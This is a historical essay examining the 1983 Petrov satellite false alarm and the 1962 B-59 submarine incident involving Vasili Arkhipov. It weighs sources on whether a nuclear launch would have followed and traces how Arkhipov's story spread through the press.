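As the light reflected off one cloud after another, the computer counted one launch, then a second, and eventually five. If all five detections had the same cause, the later ones added almost no evidence to the first. But the software treated them as confirmation and raised the warning from a single launch to a missile attack.

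Forden and colleagues call this explanation "the guess now", and they write "if there were indeed high clouds" because they had worked out the geometry but had not looked up the weather. They found some support in the fact that the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the eastern Atlantic as a backup in 1984, so that two satellites would see the missile fields from very different angles and a reflection could not cause a false alarm on both at once. Podvig, citing Votintsev's memoir, reports that the commission found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting, which also fits the explanation. Sunlight may thus have triggered the false alarm, and poor programming may have let it through. Hoffman reported that engineers rewrote the program that was meant to filter out such reflections. Weather records from Montana could test whether there were high clouds.

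### Was he punished?

Petrov's superiors praised him, then questioned him hard, and in the end gave him no reward. The defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, ordered an inquiry. When the investigators asked Petrov why he had not written everything down, he replied that he had a phone in one hand and an intercom in the other, "and I don't have a third hand". The system's chief designer was apparently in trouble too, since Podvig mentions a semi-official history in which Ustinov has a "stern conversation" with the designer.

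It is harder to say how much this harmed his career. The Sun Journal article says the army refused to promote him further, but also that he kept working command shifts and denied that anyone had persecuted him. The BBC reported in 1998 that he moved to a less sensitive post. Lebedev says Petrov retired because he was exhausted from the stress, while Libak says he retired because his wife was ill. A reprimand and a lost medal were poor treatment for someone who had been right, but many retellings exaggerate when they describe him as ruined. One of Petrov's neighbours told Libak that a man who had ignored such a warning would have been imprisoned or shot, but Petrov was living on a pension a few doors away.

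### Would a launch have followed?

Physics Today credits Petrov's quick thinking with averting nuclear war. *Petrov Day*, a post on the Oxford University blog Practical Ethics, states the assumption behind such claims, which is that official Soviet strategy was to launch on warning. Lebedev went further and said Petrov had a button that would start the counter-attack. Petrov later told the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that the button had never worked, because military psychologists did not want one person to make that decision.

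Podvig's 2022 article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project is the most careful case against the claim. It runs as follows:

1. The story works only if the Soviet Union was ready to launch on warning. Podvig thinks people assume this because the United States was. (The National Security Archive dates the American policy to the late 1970s.) The Soviet Union had instead chosen a deep second strike, and in the 1980s it was moving towards launch under attack.
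2. Petrov did not control whether the warning went any further, because the alarm went up the chain automatically.
3. At least three command centres above Petrov's would have assessed it, and only the very top could decide to act.
4. If everybody had believed the alarm, the most drastic result would have been the preliminary command. The launch order itself would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. There were none, so there would have been no launch.

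The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, because if the leaders really would have waited for explosions, it hardly matters how many people believed the satellite warning. The first three steps make a launch less likely, but a mistake can pass through several offices, particularly if each one trusts the office below.

In his 2025 paper, Podvig adds reasons to think Soviet leaders would have waited. Soviet planners did not feel they had to use their missiles or lose them, because a small surviving part of the force would be enough to retaliate. In one Soviet document, the military expected about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack and thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Gennady Khromov, the military-industrial veteran, told Podvig that the leaders might not have responded to a single missile, or even a single explosion, because they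 would probably have thought it was an accident.

Other false alarms support the same conclusion. In January 1978, staff at a radar station near Irkutsk ran an attack simulation on the live computer while preparing to show the system to a senior party official. A warning of Chinese missiles reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff, and the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated impact. A similar mistake followed in March 1979. Neither led anyone to start the procedure for retaliation. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent a genuine-looking order to go on alert to about thirty missile command centres, and staff at all but one recognised the error. These cases are limited evidence, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war would probably have left nobody to document it, and none of them happened in a period as tense as the autumn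 of 1983.

Podvig still thinks that Petrov fully deserves the praise, and he sees "absolutely no reason to doubt" Petrov's account. Petrov did not know what the centres above him would do, and acted to prevent the worst. Podvig also admits that "we simply don't know" what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the attack. He has become more cautious about whether somebody would have recognised the alarm as false, calling this "certain" in 2022 but "likely" by 2025.

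Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, saw the danger differently. He believed that the Soviet leaders, given a report of an attack and only a couple of minutes to decide, "would make a decision to retaliate". He thought the whole Soviet system was by then "geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly to it".

Documents released since then support Blair's account of the mood. The National Security Archive (2018) published speeches from 1981 in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. In January 1983 Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, told the West German politician Hans-Jochen Vogel that the new American missiles planned for Europe could arrive in about six minutes. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Andropov was probably the only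 general secretary he had served who believed that an attack could come at any moment.

But the fear these papers describe doesn't refute Podvig's argument about procedure, because a frightened leader may still follow a plan that tells him to wait. Andropov also worried about accidents. He warned Vogel that "a drunken American sergeant" might be at the button, so he could have taken five missiles for an accident. The National Security Archive itself found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent during Able Archer, the NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow six weeks after the Petrov incident.

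Blair's position is stronger on whether Soviet leaders could have launched on warning alone. Podvig accepts that the Soviet system made this technically possible, so waiting for explosions was a policy that leaders could have abandoned. It is also unclear whether everything Podvig describes was in place by September 1983. In his 2025 account, the leaders send the preliminary command from portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases", but Hoffman reported that these were still under development when the alarm went off. Forden and colleagues, including Podvig, wrote in 2000 that it was "unclear what launch authority arrangements were in place at that time".

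Podvig and Blair disagree about what Soviet leaders would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack after five minutes. The radars would have needed roughly ten more minutes to show that nothing was coming. Podvig expects the General Staff to have spent that time checking and, at most, issuing the preliminary command. Blair thought a nervous leadership might not have waited that long. Podvig has the better evidence, since he can point to how the Soviet Union designed its forces and how it behaved in earlier alarms, whereas Blair's case depends on what a few frightened old men would have done in a situation they never met. A launch was therefore unlikely, but the risk was not so small that Petrov's report of a false alarm was worthless.

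The Russian government took Podvig's side early. In its statement on Petrov's 2006 award, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could even consider using nuclear weapons "on the basis of data from a single source or a system", and that radars, satellites and intelligence reports would all have had to agree. Moscow had an obvious interest in saying so, because Russia had inherited both the weapons and the warning system, and Petrov was being honored in New York as the man whose good sense alone had stopped them from causing a catastrophe. Forden and colleagues had already noticed that Russian experts resented Western suggestions of incompetence, and that some Russians denied there had ever been a false alarm.

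The mission could still be right about the need for confirmation, and Podvig, who has no such interest, reaches a similar conclusion about the risk. But "even considered" goes too far. If the alarm reached the General Staff automatically, a single source had already brought the matter to the people whose job was to consider it.

### What evidence would decide it?

The most useful document would be the log of the General Staff's command centre for that night. If the duty officers there had dismissed the alarm before they heard from Petrov, he made little difference. If they had started calling the leadership and stopped when his report came in, the standard version would be much more plausible. The commission's report to Ustinov should cover the same minutes, and it might also show what Petrov's instructions required of him.

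Historians would need to see the General Staff's standing orders for September 1983 to decide between Podvig and Blair. If the orders forbade any launch before explosions on Soviet soil, that would nearly settle the question. If they let the leaders fire on a confirmed warning, Petrov's decision mattered much more, because he was the first person in the chain who had to confirm the warning. Even then, nobody could be certain what Andropov would have done if somebody had woken him.

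## How did the Arkhipov story reach the public?

US destroyer crews noted in their deck logs when they dropped practice depth charges and when B-59 surfaced, and specialists had long known that the Navy hunted Soviet submarines during the missile crisis. But the Navy did not know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, so its records did not show that the hunt might have ended in a nuclear explosion. Only the men aboard B-59 could tell that part of the story, and they kept it from the public for more than thirty years.

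### The report of December 1962

In December 1962, before briefing political and military leaders in Moscow, the submarine commanders drafted a report that mentions no incident on B-59. The National Security Archive (2022) thinks Arkhipov probably wrote it, since he was the main speaker at the briefing. The draft covers the preparations, the weather and the American forces, whose combat capabilities it describes as "a hundred times stronger than ours". It explains that three of the four boats had to surface, and even claims that somebody fired a torpedo at B-36, which escaped by diving very fast. The Archive infers from the omission of B-59 that the commanders meant to keep the incident secret.

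Perhaps they did keep it secret, but the draft would look the same if there had been nothing to report. The alleged torpedo attack makes secrecy a little more likely. Its inclusion shows that the commanders were willing to report dramatic events, at least those that made the Americans look bad. A Soviet captain who had ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo without permission would have embarrassed the navy and probably ruined himself.

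The officers also faced hostility at the navy's formal review. Krulwich (2016), in *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man*, repeats the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi's story that the marshal in charge smashed his glasses on the table and walked out when he heard about the conditions aboard.

Ryurik Ketov, who had commanded B-4, gave the draft to Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive in July 2012. By then the B-59 story had been famous for ten years.

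### A newspaper article in 1995

Mozgovoi published the story in 1995 in the Moscow newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, drawing on his interview with Vadim Orlov, the head of B-59's radio-interception group. Arkhipov (1997), in *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, dated the article to the middle of that year and called its headline, "In Case of Ambush—Use Nuclear Weapons", odious. People often date the story's first appearance to 2002, and the Archive may have encouraged the mistake. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a collection of documents on the Archive's website, wrote that Mozgovoi "began the revelations" that spring with a book.

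Some Western authors already knew Mozgovoi's work. *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), a respected history of the missile crisis, cited a 1995 interview with one of the four submarine captains, according to *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003), a review of the evidence for a Canadian naval history journal. Mozgovoi also interviewed former submariners for *Blind Man's Bluff* (1998), an American book about submarine espionage. Yet in the summer of 2002 the Associated Press still described the B-59 incident as "previously unknown".

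Meanwhile, the Russian veterans had started to publish their own accounts. Aleksei Dubivko, who had commanded B-36, contributed a memoir, *In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea*, to a Moscow collection in 1998. He begins by remarking that the mass media had recently taken an interest in the submarine brigade. He says many participants wanted a "truthful representation" of events that would show the sailors' patriotism and courage, which sounds like a reply to articles such as Mozgovoi's.

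English-language readers learned about the nuclear torpedoes before they learned about the quarrel on B-59. *Submarines* (Cole, 2001), a short item published in May on the military website StrategyPage, reported that Vitaly Agafonov, a retired Soviet admiral, had confirmed that each submarine carried one. Cole added that nobody would ever know whether the crews could have got within range of American warships.

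It is hard to say why the 1995 article had so little effect abroad. Language must be one reason, and the headline may be another, since it emphasized an order to use nuclear weapons and did not indicate that anyone had refused.

### The summer of 2002

Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002) retold the story at greater length. ("Foxtrot" was NATO's name for this class of submarine.) The 122-page book draws on interviews with seventeen veteran submarine officers, and less than half of it concerns the encounters near Cuba. It came out only in Russian, and Burr and Blanton say that ordinary bookshops did not sell it.

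News agencies spread the book's account further than the publisher could. The Russian agency TASS reported on the book on 19 June, and four days later a Melbourne newspaper ran the headline "Soviets Set to Fire". The *Southeast Missourian* ran the Associated Press report, by Isachenkov (2002), on 15 July. The report contains most of the familiar elements of the story but does not mention Arkhipov. In this version, the captain armed the torpedo, "controlled his anger" and surfaced.

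In Orlov's own text, Savitsky controls his temper before he consults Arkhipov, so Isachenkov had not missed anything obvious. Readers of the agency report that summer would have concluded that Savitsky nearly caused a disaster and then prevented it himself. Mozgovoi told Isachenkov that Savitsky was the only one of the four captains to consider using a weapon without authority, but that it was hard to blame him, given the pressure on his crew.

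Peter Huchthausen's *October Fury* followed in the autumn. Huchthausen, a retired US Navy captain and former naval attaché in Moscow, had been an ensign on the destroyer *Blandy* when it forced another of the submarines, B-130, to surface. He interviewed some of his old shipmates and thirteen Russian officers, including five of Mozgovoi's sources.

His book describes a nuclear scare aboard B-130. The captain, Nikolai Shumkov, orders his torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one, to impress the political officer. A security officer warns him that nobody may arm the weapon without permission from headquarters, and then faints. Shumkov tells his subordinates that he never meant to fire it, "because we would go up with it if we did". This story has not become famous, perhaps because it is more farcical than heroic.

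Drent admired both books but did not trust them completely. Huchthausen wrote in a novelistic style and invented dialogue. Both authors depended on what old sailors remembered after forty years, and Drent thought these memories contained a good deal of *vranyo*, a Russian tradition of leg-pulling. For example, Huchthausen describes an American destroyer passing bread and cigarettes to B-59 on a line, which Drent called "almost certainly apocryphal". Neither author used Arkhipov, who died in 1998, as a source.

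### Havana

The story became international news at a conference in Havana from 11 to 13 October 2002, on the fortieth anniversary of the Cuban missile crisis. The National Security Archive organised it with the Cuban government and Brown University's Watson Institute. According to *Russians, Cubans, Americans relive 1962 'Missile' Crisis* (Waters, 2002), about 200 people took part, talking for two days and visiting the remains of a missile site on the third.

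Fidel Castro attended most of the sessions. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, led the American delegation. He had already been to five conferences on the crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *Missile Crisis Conference connects Bay of Pigs to Soviet missiles in Cuba* (2002), and said he had come to learn more about the nuclear danger and why the world had escaped it. Kennedy's aides Theodore Sorensen, Arthur Schlesinger and Richard Goodwin also attended, as did Robert Kennedy's widow, Ethel. The Soviet veterans included General Anatoly Gribkov, who had supervised the building of the missile bases.

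Orlov came from Russia to Havana and met Captain John Peterson, the American watch officer who had ordered the practice depth charges. Peterson regarded the charges as routine signals but acknowledged that they might have sounded very different to the submariners beneath his destroyer, according to the National Security Archive (2012), which published video of both men.

The organisers closed the conference room to the press, but each afternoon they summarised the discussion for reporters and handed out documents. Most of what newspapers printed about B-59 came from these briefings and documents. On 11 October the documents included American deck logs, which show depth charges at 4.59 and 5.29 in the afternoon, and an English translation of Orlov's text from Mozgovoi's book. The accompanying press release, the National Security Archive's *Havana conference on Cuban missile crisis reveals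 dangers unknown at the time* (2002), said that the Navy had "dropped grenades on nuclear-armed Soviet sub". It named Orlov and Peterson but did not mention Arkhipov.

The main press account of Orlov's conference remarks is the *Washington Post* article *40 Years After Missile Crisis, Players Swap Stories in Cuba*. In it, Sullivan reports Orlov as saying that B-59 could fire its nuclear torpedo if three officers aboard approved, and that two of them wanted to shoot but the third said no. Orlov's written text describes no vote. He may have said more in his Havana talk than he had written for Mozgovoi, since the Archive later described the talk as "an updated account", or Sullivan may have received the story in a simplified form.

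### "A guy named Arkhipov saved the world"

The press release did not mention Arkhipov, but Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, made him the centre of the story when he spoke to reporters. The fullest version of Blanton's remark is in *Papers*, an agency report printed on 12 October in the Lawrence Journal-World, a Kansas newspaper: "The sound bite here is that a guy named Arkhipov saved the world." Sullivan quoted only the second half of the sentence. Lloyd, who covered the conference for the *Boston Globe*, reported in *Soviets Close to Using A-Bomb in 1962 Crisis, Forum is Told* that Blanton called this "the lesson" of the episode.

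Blanton may have made the remark several times in slightly different words, or the reporters may have tidied it. Either way, readers lost his description of it as a sound bite, which warned that it was a simplification. Without that warning, they would take the remark as a historian's considered judgement, and the *Globe*'s version makes it sound like the main finding of the conference.

The reporters also disagreed about what Arkhipov had done, and the *Los Angeles Times* and the *New York Times* did not mention him, although the *Los Angeles Times* quoted Blanton's briefing on Friday evening. The Los Angeles Times' *Near Disaster in ’62 Missile Crisis Comes to Light* says that crew members considered using the weapon and then surfaced. The *New York Times* article survives in Euro-Cuba News' *Missile Crisis Special (1)* (2002), an email newsletter from London.

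| Report | Blanton's remark | Why B-59 did not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Journal-World, 12 October | "The sound bite here is that a guy named Arkhipov saved the world" | Arkhipov tells Savitsky that the condition for firing, a ruptured hull, has not been met |
| Sullivan, *Washington Post*, 13 October | "A guy named Arkhipov saved the world" | Three officers must approve, and the third says no |
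| Lloyd, *Boston Globe*, 13 October | "The lesson from this is that a guy called Vasili Arkhipov saved the world" | Arkhipov persuades the captain to wait for instructions from Moscow |
| Los Angeles Times, 13 October | Not quoted | The crew considers the weapon, then surfaces |
| *New York Times*, in Euro-Cuba News, 14 October | Not quoted | The commander relents after conferring with other officers |

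The *New York Times* stayed closest to Orlov's text. The three reports that quote Blanton each describe a different way that Arkhipov stopped the launch, and none of these is in the passage Orlov wrote for Mozgovoi. Because the reporters were covering the same event on the same weekend, the differences suggest that nobody had given them a settled account of what Arkhipov said. The three versions could still all be partly true, since an officer might mention the hull, Moscow and his own objection in one conversation.

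The *Globe* article's account of the evidence is also confused. Lloyd calls Orlov's recollections a "Soviet intelligence report" and says it was declassified shortly before Arkhipov died. She adds that Blanton considered Arkhipov's role confirmed because Arkhipov had not denied it. This is probably a garbled reference to Mozgovoi's 1995 article, which Arkhipov had publicly condemned. According to Lloyd, comparing Orlov's story with the deck logs also persuaded Blanton. The logs confirm the depth charges and the surfacing, but the American sailors who kept them aboard destroyers could not have heard what two Soviet officers said to each other inside the submarine.

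Sullivan's version spread fastest. On 14 October the *International Herald Tribune* ran his story on its front page under the headline "One Word From Nuclear War", which is listed in the National Security Archive's *Selected Media Coverage of the 40th Anniversary Conference*. The same day, London's *Daily Telegraph* repeated Blanton's remark from the *Post*. Its reporter, writing from Washington, turned the disagreement into "a fierce, shouting debate" among the officers.

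The Archive's list has 32 items from about two weeks, including reports by the main American television networks. Many concern Iraq. President Bush was deciding whether to invade, and people at the conference argued about whether Kennedy's example supported him. The debate about Iraq gave editors a reason to run stories about 1962, much as worries about Russia's failing satellites had helped the Petrov story in 1999.

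Blanton was more careful when he had more space. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, an online discussion with *Washington Post* readers on 16 October, Blanton (2002) said that "cooler heads prevailed" and that Arkhipov "calmed the captain down", but did not mention a vote or a veto. On 31 October, he and William Burr described Orlov's account of the order to prepare the torpedo as controversial, and reported that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given it. They also reported that Orlov, interviewed in Moscow a few days after the conference, thought an accident had been a greater danger than a deliberate launch. These qualifications were available within three weeks of the sound bite, but they were much harder to fit into a headline.

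Later writers mostly repeated the remark without the doubts. O'Brien's *Who?*, an article for the *Gentleman's Journal*, has "The 'guy who saved the world'" in its title and says that Arkhipov "over-ruled" Savitsky and ordered the submarine to surface. In the account from the summer of 2002, Savitsky controlled himself and gave that order, but O'Brien credits Arkhipov with both.

### The fiftieth anniversary and after

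On 23 October 2012, American public television broadcast *The Man Who Saved the World*, an episode of the history series *Secrets of the Dead*. It shares its title with the Danish film about Petrov. The episode combines interviews with scenes of actors playing the officers of B-59 as the submarine runs out of air. The next day, the Archive quoted a *New York Times* reviewer who had called the dramatised confrontation "overheated".

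The broadcaster PBS made the rules for firing sound more definite than the newspapers had in 2002. According to its summary, the captain and the political officer each held half of a key, and the two halves together unlocked the firing mechanism. It says Arkhipov also had to agree on B-59, because he was "commander of the entire submarine fleet" and could veto a launch. He was actually the brigade's chief of staff, a much lower post. The summary also calls the weapon he refused to fire a "missile", but it was a torpedo.

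The film brought new witnesses to a large audience. Ketov, the former captain of B-4, says in it that he had a written order allowing him to release his nuclear torpedo and would have fired on command "without a second thought". Krulwich reports that Ketov and Arkhipov's widow, Olga, both say on camera that Arkhipov told them about the confrontation. Their evidence is second-hand, but it doesn't depend on Orlov, whose testimony was the basis for almost everything published until then.

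For the anniversary, the Archive published not only the Havana videos but also a Soviet map of the submarines' positions, a report by Northern Fleet headquarters and the diary of a submariner named Anatoly Andreyev. It also pointed out that American listening posts had been locating the submarines by their short bursts of radio traffic since late September 1962, even though nobody could decipher the messages. Both Huchthausen and the film had missed this tracking.

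Krulwich's article appeared on *National Geographic*'s website on 25 March 2016 and relied heavily on the film. He quotes Blanton in the *Globe*'s wording, "guy called Vasili Arkhipov", but omits "the lesson from this is". He also makes some common mistakes. He describes Arkhipov as a flotilla commander responsible for three submarines, and he says the Americans learned about the torpedoes at a fiftieth-anniversary reunion, a date ten years too late.

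He is more candid than most popular writers about what is unknown. He says that "the exact details are controversial" and that Arkhipov's exact words are lost. He still gives Arkhipov's argument, that charges exploding to the left and right, always off target, must be signals, and attributes it to Mozgovoi, Orlov and an unnamed American writer. Near the end he says "everyone agrees" that Arkhipov stopped the captain, but in 2002 the other submarine commanders had doubted that the captain gave any order that needed stopping.

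Arkhipov received a posthumous prize the year after Krulwich's article. His own account of the voyage first appeared in English in October 2022, when the Archive published a translation of the Russian text it had downloaded from a naval academy's website in 2014. English-language writers had by then been telling his story for twenty years without being able to quote him.

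## Did Arkhipov veto a nuclear launch?

Arkhipov probably helped to calm Savitsky, the captain of B-59, but there is no good evidence that he held a veto or cast a deciding vote. Accounts also differ on when the danger arose. Vadim Orlov said that Savitsky ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo while the submarine was submerged and practice depth charges were exploding around it. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, placed the crisis after B-59 had surfaced, when an American aircraft dazzled the men on its bridge. Most retellings combine the two accounts into a single argument underwater.

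### Orlov, who was below

Orlov, the head of B-59's nine-man radio-interception group, was 25 and had never been on a long submarine patrol. As the American ships closed in, he and the navigator plotted their movements on a chart, so he probably worked close to the control room. In the translation published by the National Security Archive, he does not say where he was when Savitsky gave the order.

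Orlov's account is milder than the standard version. Savitsky's command to assemble the nuclear torpedo "to battle readiness" is an order to prepare the weapon, not yet to fire it. He is guessing when he shouts that "maybe the war has already started up there". He has his anger under control by the time he consults Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and Orlov does not report what either advised. B-59 signals by sonar that it is coming up, and the American ships slow down.

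The crew did not keep the nuclear torpedo fully ready for use. According to Stricker's *Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023), each submarine had an officer assigned to its nuclear torpedo. He slept beside it, carried the only keys for loading it, and would have had to prepare it. Orlov does not say what, if anything, this officer did after Savitsky's order.

Reporters in Havana turned the consultation into a vote. In the *Washington Post*'s version, two officers wanted to fire and a third refused. Lloyd wrote that Arkhipov "prevailed on his fellow officers", which implies that he had to persuade more than one, but she didn't say how many. Later writers named the second officer who wanted to fire. In The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020), Maslennikov agrees with the order to fire.

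Stricker attributes the shouted threat to sink the Americans to a political officer called "Valentin Grigorievich", which was actually Savitsky's first name and patronymic. Orlov was using the polite Russian way of referring to him. The claim that Maslennikov wanted to fire seems to originate in what reporters understood Orlov to say in Havana.

Orlov may have described a vote at the conference, but four days later he told Svetlana Savranskaya, who directs the Archive's Russian programmes, that the main danger had been an accident. That would seem odd if he had just said that two of three senior officers voted for a nuclear launch. The other captains' doubts about Savitsky's order are weaker evidence, because none of them was aboard B-59.

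### Arkhipov, who was on the bridge

Arkhipov gave his talk in Moscow on 14 October 1997, at a conference marking the thirty-fifth anniversary of the crisis. Savitsky had died by then, but the captains of the other three submarines attended. Arkhipov began with Mozgovoi's 1995 article, which he said was meant to "denigrate and defame prominent Soviet military and naval leaders". He called it part of a plan to destroy the Soviet Armed Forces.

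He named five of these leaders, but not Savitsky. One of the five was "Rassokho", evidently the Vice-Admiral Rassokha who, Ketov recalled, had told the captains when to use their nuclear torpedoes. The article's headline suggested that the high command had encouraged the use of nuclear weapons, and this may therefore have angered Arkhipov more than anything Mozgovoi wrote about B-59.

Much of Arkhipov's talk concerns the voyage. The navy had told the submarines to travel secretly, but at twice the speed at which they could stay hidden. On 18 October, B-59's radio team intercepted a French message reporting that Soviet submarines had entered the Atlantic. Once the Americans found them, the signalling explosions "banged and echoed" through the compartments for several days and depressed the crews. Arkhipov then discussed B-59, which he called "the most typical" of the boats the Americans had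 caught.

When the submarine surfaced, he said, an aircraft carrier, nine destroyers and seven aircraft were around it. Planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower (the raised structure with the bridge on top), shone searchlights, and fired more than 300 cannon shells. Destroyers cut across the submarine's path and pointed their guns at it, while Americans shouted through loudspeakers for it to stop its engines.

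Arkhipov explained why the submarine had not used its weapons by citing the captain's battle instructions. Point 8 required the captain to keep his weapons ready during the passage. It allowed him to use conventional ones on an order from the navy's commander-in-chief, or "in case of an armed attack at the submarine". Savitsky therefore had to judge whether the cannon fire counted as an attack. Arkhipov described how a captain might have got this wrong. After the first burst, the captain could have ordered an emergency dive "instinctively, without contemplation", and once the boat was under water, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or past it.

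In his telling, the searchlights prevented this. The plane switched them on one to three seconds before it opened fire, and they blinded the men on the bridge. The captain "physically could not give any orders". By the time he could see again, the plane was clearly firing past and alongside the submarine. The plane made twelve passes, and the later ones worried the crew less.

Arkhipov finished by explaining how little the captains had known. Their link to naval headquarters was unreliable, and they followed the crisis through snatches of American public radio. They learned how close war had been only when they got home, where a vice-admiral told them, "We did not even expect you to come back alive." Arkhipov praised the crews for their courage and patriotism. He mentioned nothing he had done himself, and he used the word "nuclear" only when he quoted the headline.

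The National Security Archive thinks the talk "implicitly confirms" that Savitsky could have used the nuclear torpedo. Some evidence supports this reading. Arkhipov presented the emergency dive as a possibility, and Ketov later said that Savitsky ordered it. Arkhipov also said that, of all the forces in the Cuban operation, the submarines had come "closest to using their weapons".

Taken literally, though, the talk contradicts the famous story. If Savitsky could not give any orders, he did not order a dive or a torpedo, and nobody had to talk him out of it. Arkhipov did not describe an outburst under water either. He had reasons to leave things out, since his comrade was dead and he had just condemned a journalist for telling the story. The talk is compatible with a confrontation on the bridge but hardly confirms one. Arkhipov's failure to deny the incident does not help Blanton's case either,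 because he attacked the motives behind the article and avoided its main claim.

### Ketov, who was on another submarine

Ketov gave the clearest account of what Arkhipov is supposed to have done, although he was aboard B-4 at the time. Savranskaya interviewed him on 12 July 2012, almost fifty years after the event and fourteen years after Arkhipov's death. Ketov had the story from Arkhipov, as he said in the television film broadcast that autumn. The National Security Archive summarises the interview as follows:

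1. B-59 surfaces at night to charge its batteries. The American aircraft and ships startle Savitsky, who believes that he is under attack and that war has begun.
2. He calls for an urgent dive and for the crew to prepare torpedo number 1, which has the nuclear warhead.
3. He tries to go below, but the signals officer and his equipment are blocking the narrow way down from the conning tower.
4. Arkhipov, still on the tower, sees that the Americans are signalling and not attacking. He calls Savitsky back and calms him down.
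5. Nobody passes the order to the officer in charge of the torpedo. B-59 signals to the Americans to stop their provocations.

In this account, Arkhipov points out something the captain has failed to see, rather than overruling him on a question of policy. There is no vote, and Maslennikov plays no part. In the standard version, by contrast, Arkhipov refuses his consent while two other officers insist on firing.

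Ketov's account is second-hand, but it fits well with Arkhipov's talk: both men described a captain dazzled on the bridge, a possible emergency dive, and a moment when it became clear that the Americans were not attacking. The main difference is that Ketov said Savitsky gave the order, whereas Arkhipov said only that a captain might have given it. Arkhipov could easily have told a friend something in private that he would not say at a conference. But Ketov had also had ten years to absorb the version that became famous in Havana, and nobody can now tell which details he heard from Arkhipov and which he read.

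### Leonenko and Mikhailov, who were also below

Anatoly Leonenko, who commanded a torpedo unit on B-59, and Viktor Mikhailov, who led the navigation group, also left accounts. Their recollections became widely known through Serhii Plokhy's history of the crisis, *Nuclear Folly*. According to the British pacifist newspaper Peace News, which summarised what Plokhy took from them, both men agreed that Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo readied while B-59 was under water, then changed his mind and surfaced. Orlov is therefore no longer the only witness to the order to ready the torpedo.

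In the version that Peace News draws from Plokhy, Savitsky, Arkhipov and the signals officer then go up to the bridge, and an American patrol plane flies over and fires tracer bullets. Leonenko remembered that the noise made it impossible to talk in the control room. Savitsky scrambles down and gives a second order, to prepare the nuclear torpedo in tube 1, aimed at the nearby destroyer *Cony*. The signals officer gets stuck with his searchlight while following him. Arkhipov is still on the bridge, so he sees the *Cony* flashing an apology for the plane's behaviour. He shouts down to Savitsky to stop the preparations, and the crew close the torpedo tube doors.

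Leonenko's account resembles Ketov's, but the two conflict on how near B-59 came to firing. In Ketov's version, the signals officer blocks Savitsky, who never gets below. In Leonenko's, Savitsky has already reached the control room and given his order, and the man stuck behind him only delays Arkhipov. If the crew had doors to close, some of them had presumably started to carry out the order by opening those doors. Leonenko worked with the torpedoes and was in a better position than Ketov to know. But the Archive notes that neither man saw the exchange on the conning tower, and nor did Mikhailov or Orlov.

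In both versions, the signals officer was there with Savitsky and Arkhipov. The Archive calls Arkhipov the only eyewitness to the scene by 1997, so the signals officer had presumably died by then, or nobody had traced him.

Leonenko's and Mikhailov's recollections appeared in a 2012 Russian collection edited by Admiral V. V. Naumov. In a 2022 Russian study of the submarine operation, M. P. Komarov valued the collection but complained that its contributors gave a one-sided picture without using documents. He compared them to soldiers who could see little from their own trenches. Komarov lists the brigade's chief of staff, the post Arkhipov held, among the contributors. The collection may reprint Arkhipov's 1997 talk, since the Archive knows of no other public statement by him.

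The new accounts also weaken the claim that Arkhipov persuaded Savitsky to surface. The American writer Tara Ross, drawing on Plokhy, points out that B-59 came up because its batteries were running low, and Orlov had also said they were practically empty. Arkhipov may have recommended surfacing, but the submarine could not have stayed down much longer whatever he said.

### What can the American records settle?

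American officers wrote their deck logs at the time, before there was any story about Arkhipov. The logs of the destroyers *Beale* and *Cony* record the submarine surfacing on the evening of 27 October. Stricker gives 4.49 p.m. for the first contact and 8.59 p.m. for the surfacing, though he mistakenly dates both to 29 October. The gap closely matches Orlov's memory that the crew had suffered "for about four hours".

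The carrier *Randolph*'s group also reported that after a helicopter crew set off surfacing signals that day, sonar picked up hatches slamming shut, "leaving no doubt that we had a submarine contact". Orlov's description of a close and noisy pursuit is therefore basically accurate.

The records also suggest that Ketov misremembered when B-59 escaped. In the Archive's summary of his account, the submarine charges its batteries and escapes the next day. But according to the list of documents in Burr and Blanton, the destroyer *Bache* was still tracking it on 28 October and the *Barry* on 29 October, and the Navy did not report that the *Barry* had lost it until 30 October. An error of a day or so does not discredit Ketov's story about the bridge, but it is a reason for caution about his exact sequence of events.

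Gary Slaughter, a young signalling officer on the *Cony*, later described B-59 surfacing from the American side. In the account published by the military news site Task & Purpose, the submarine surfaced at about nine at night, and its crew came out and took off their sweat-soaked uniforms. The *Cony* followed about 200 feet away. Slaughter used a flashing light to ask the submarine to identify itself, and Savitsky refused. In the Peace News summary, however, B-59 did identify itself.

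Slaughter also remembered the aircraft, but he said the pilot dropped incendiary devices to trigger the plane's cameras, and these gave off blinding flashes. Arkhipov remembered cannon fire, and Leonenko and Mikhailov remembered tracer bullets. The Soviet officers may have mistaken the flashes for gunfire, though Arkhipov gave a specific figure of over 300 shells. Men from both sides recalled an aircraft making an alarming pass after B-59 had surfaced. Slaughter said his captain ordered him to apologise for the pass, which gives some American support to the story that Arkhipov saw a reassuring signal.

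Firing at the *Cony* from 200 feet away would have been close to suicidal, because the nuclear explosion would have destroyed B-59 as well. The torpedo had a range of nineteen kilometres, according to Soviet planning documents, and Savitsky might have meant to dive and move away before firing. He might also have been too frightened to think about the distance. In Orlov's account, he expected to die.

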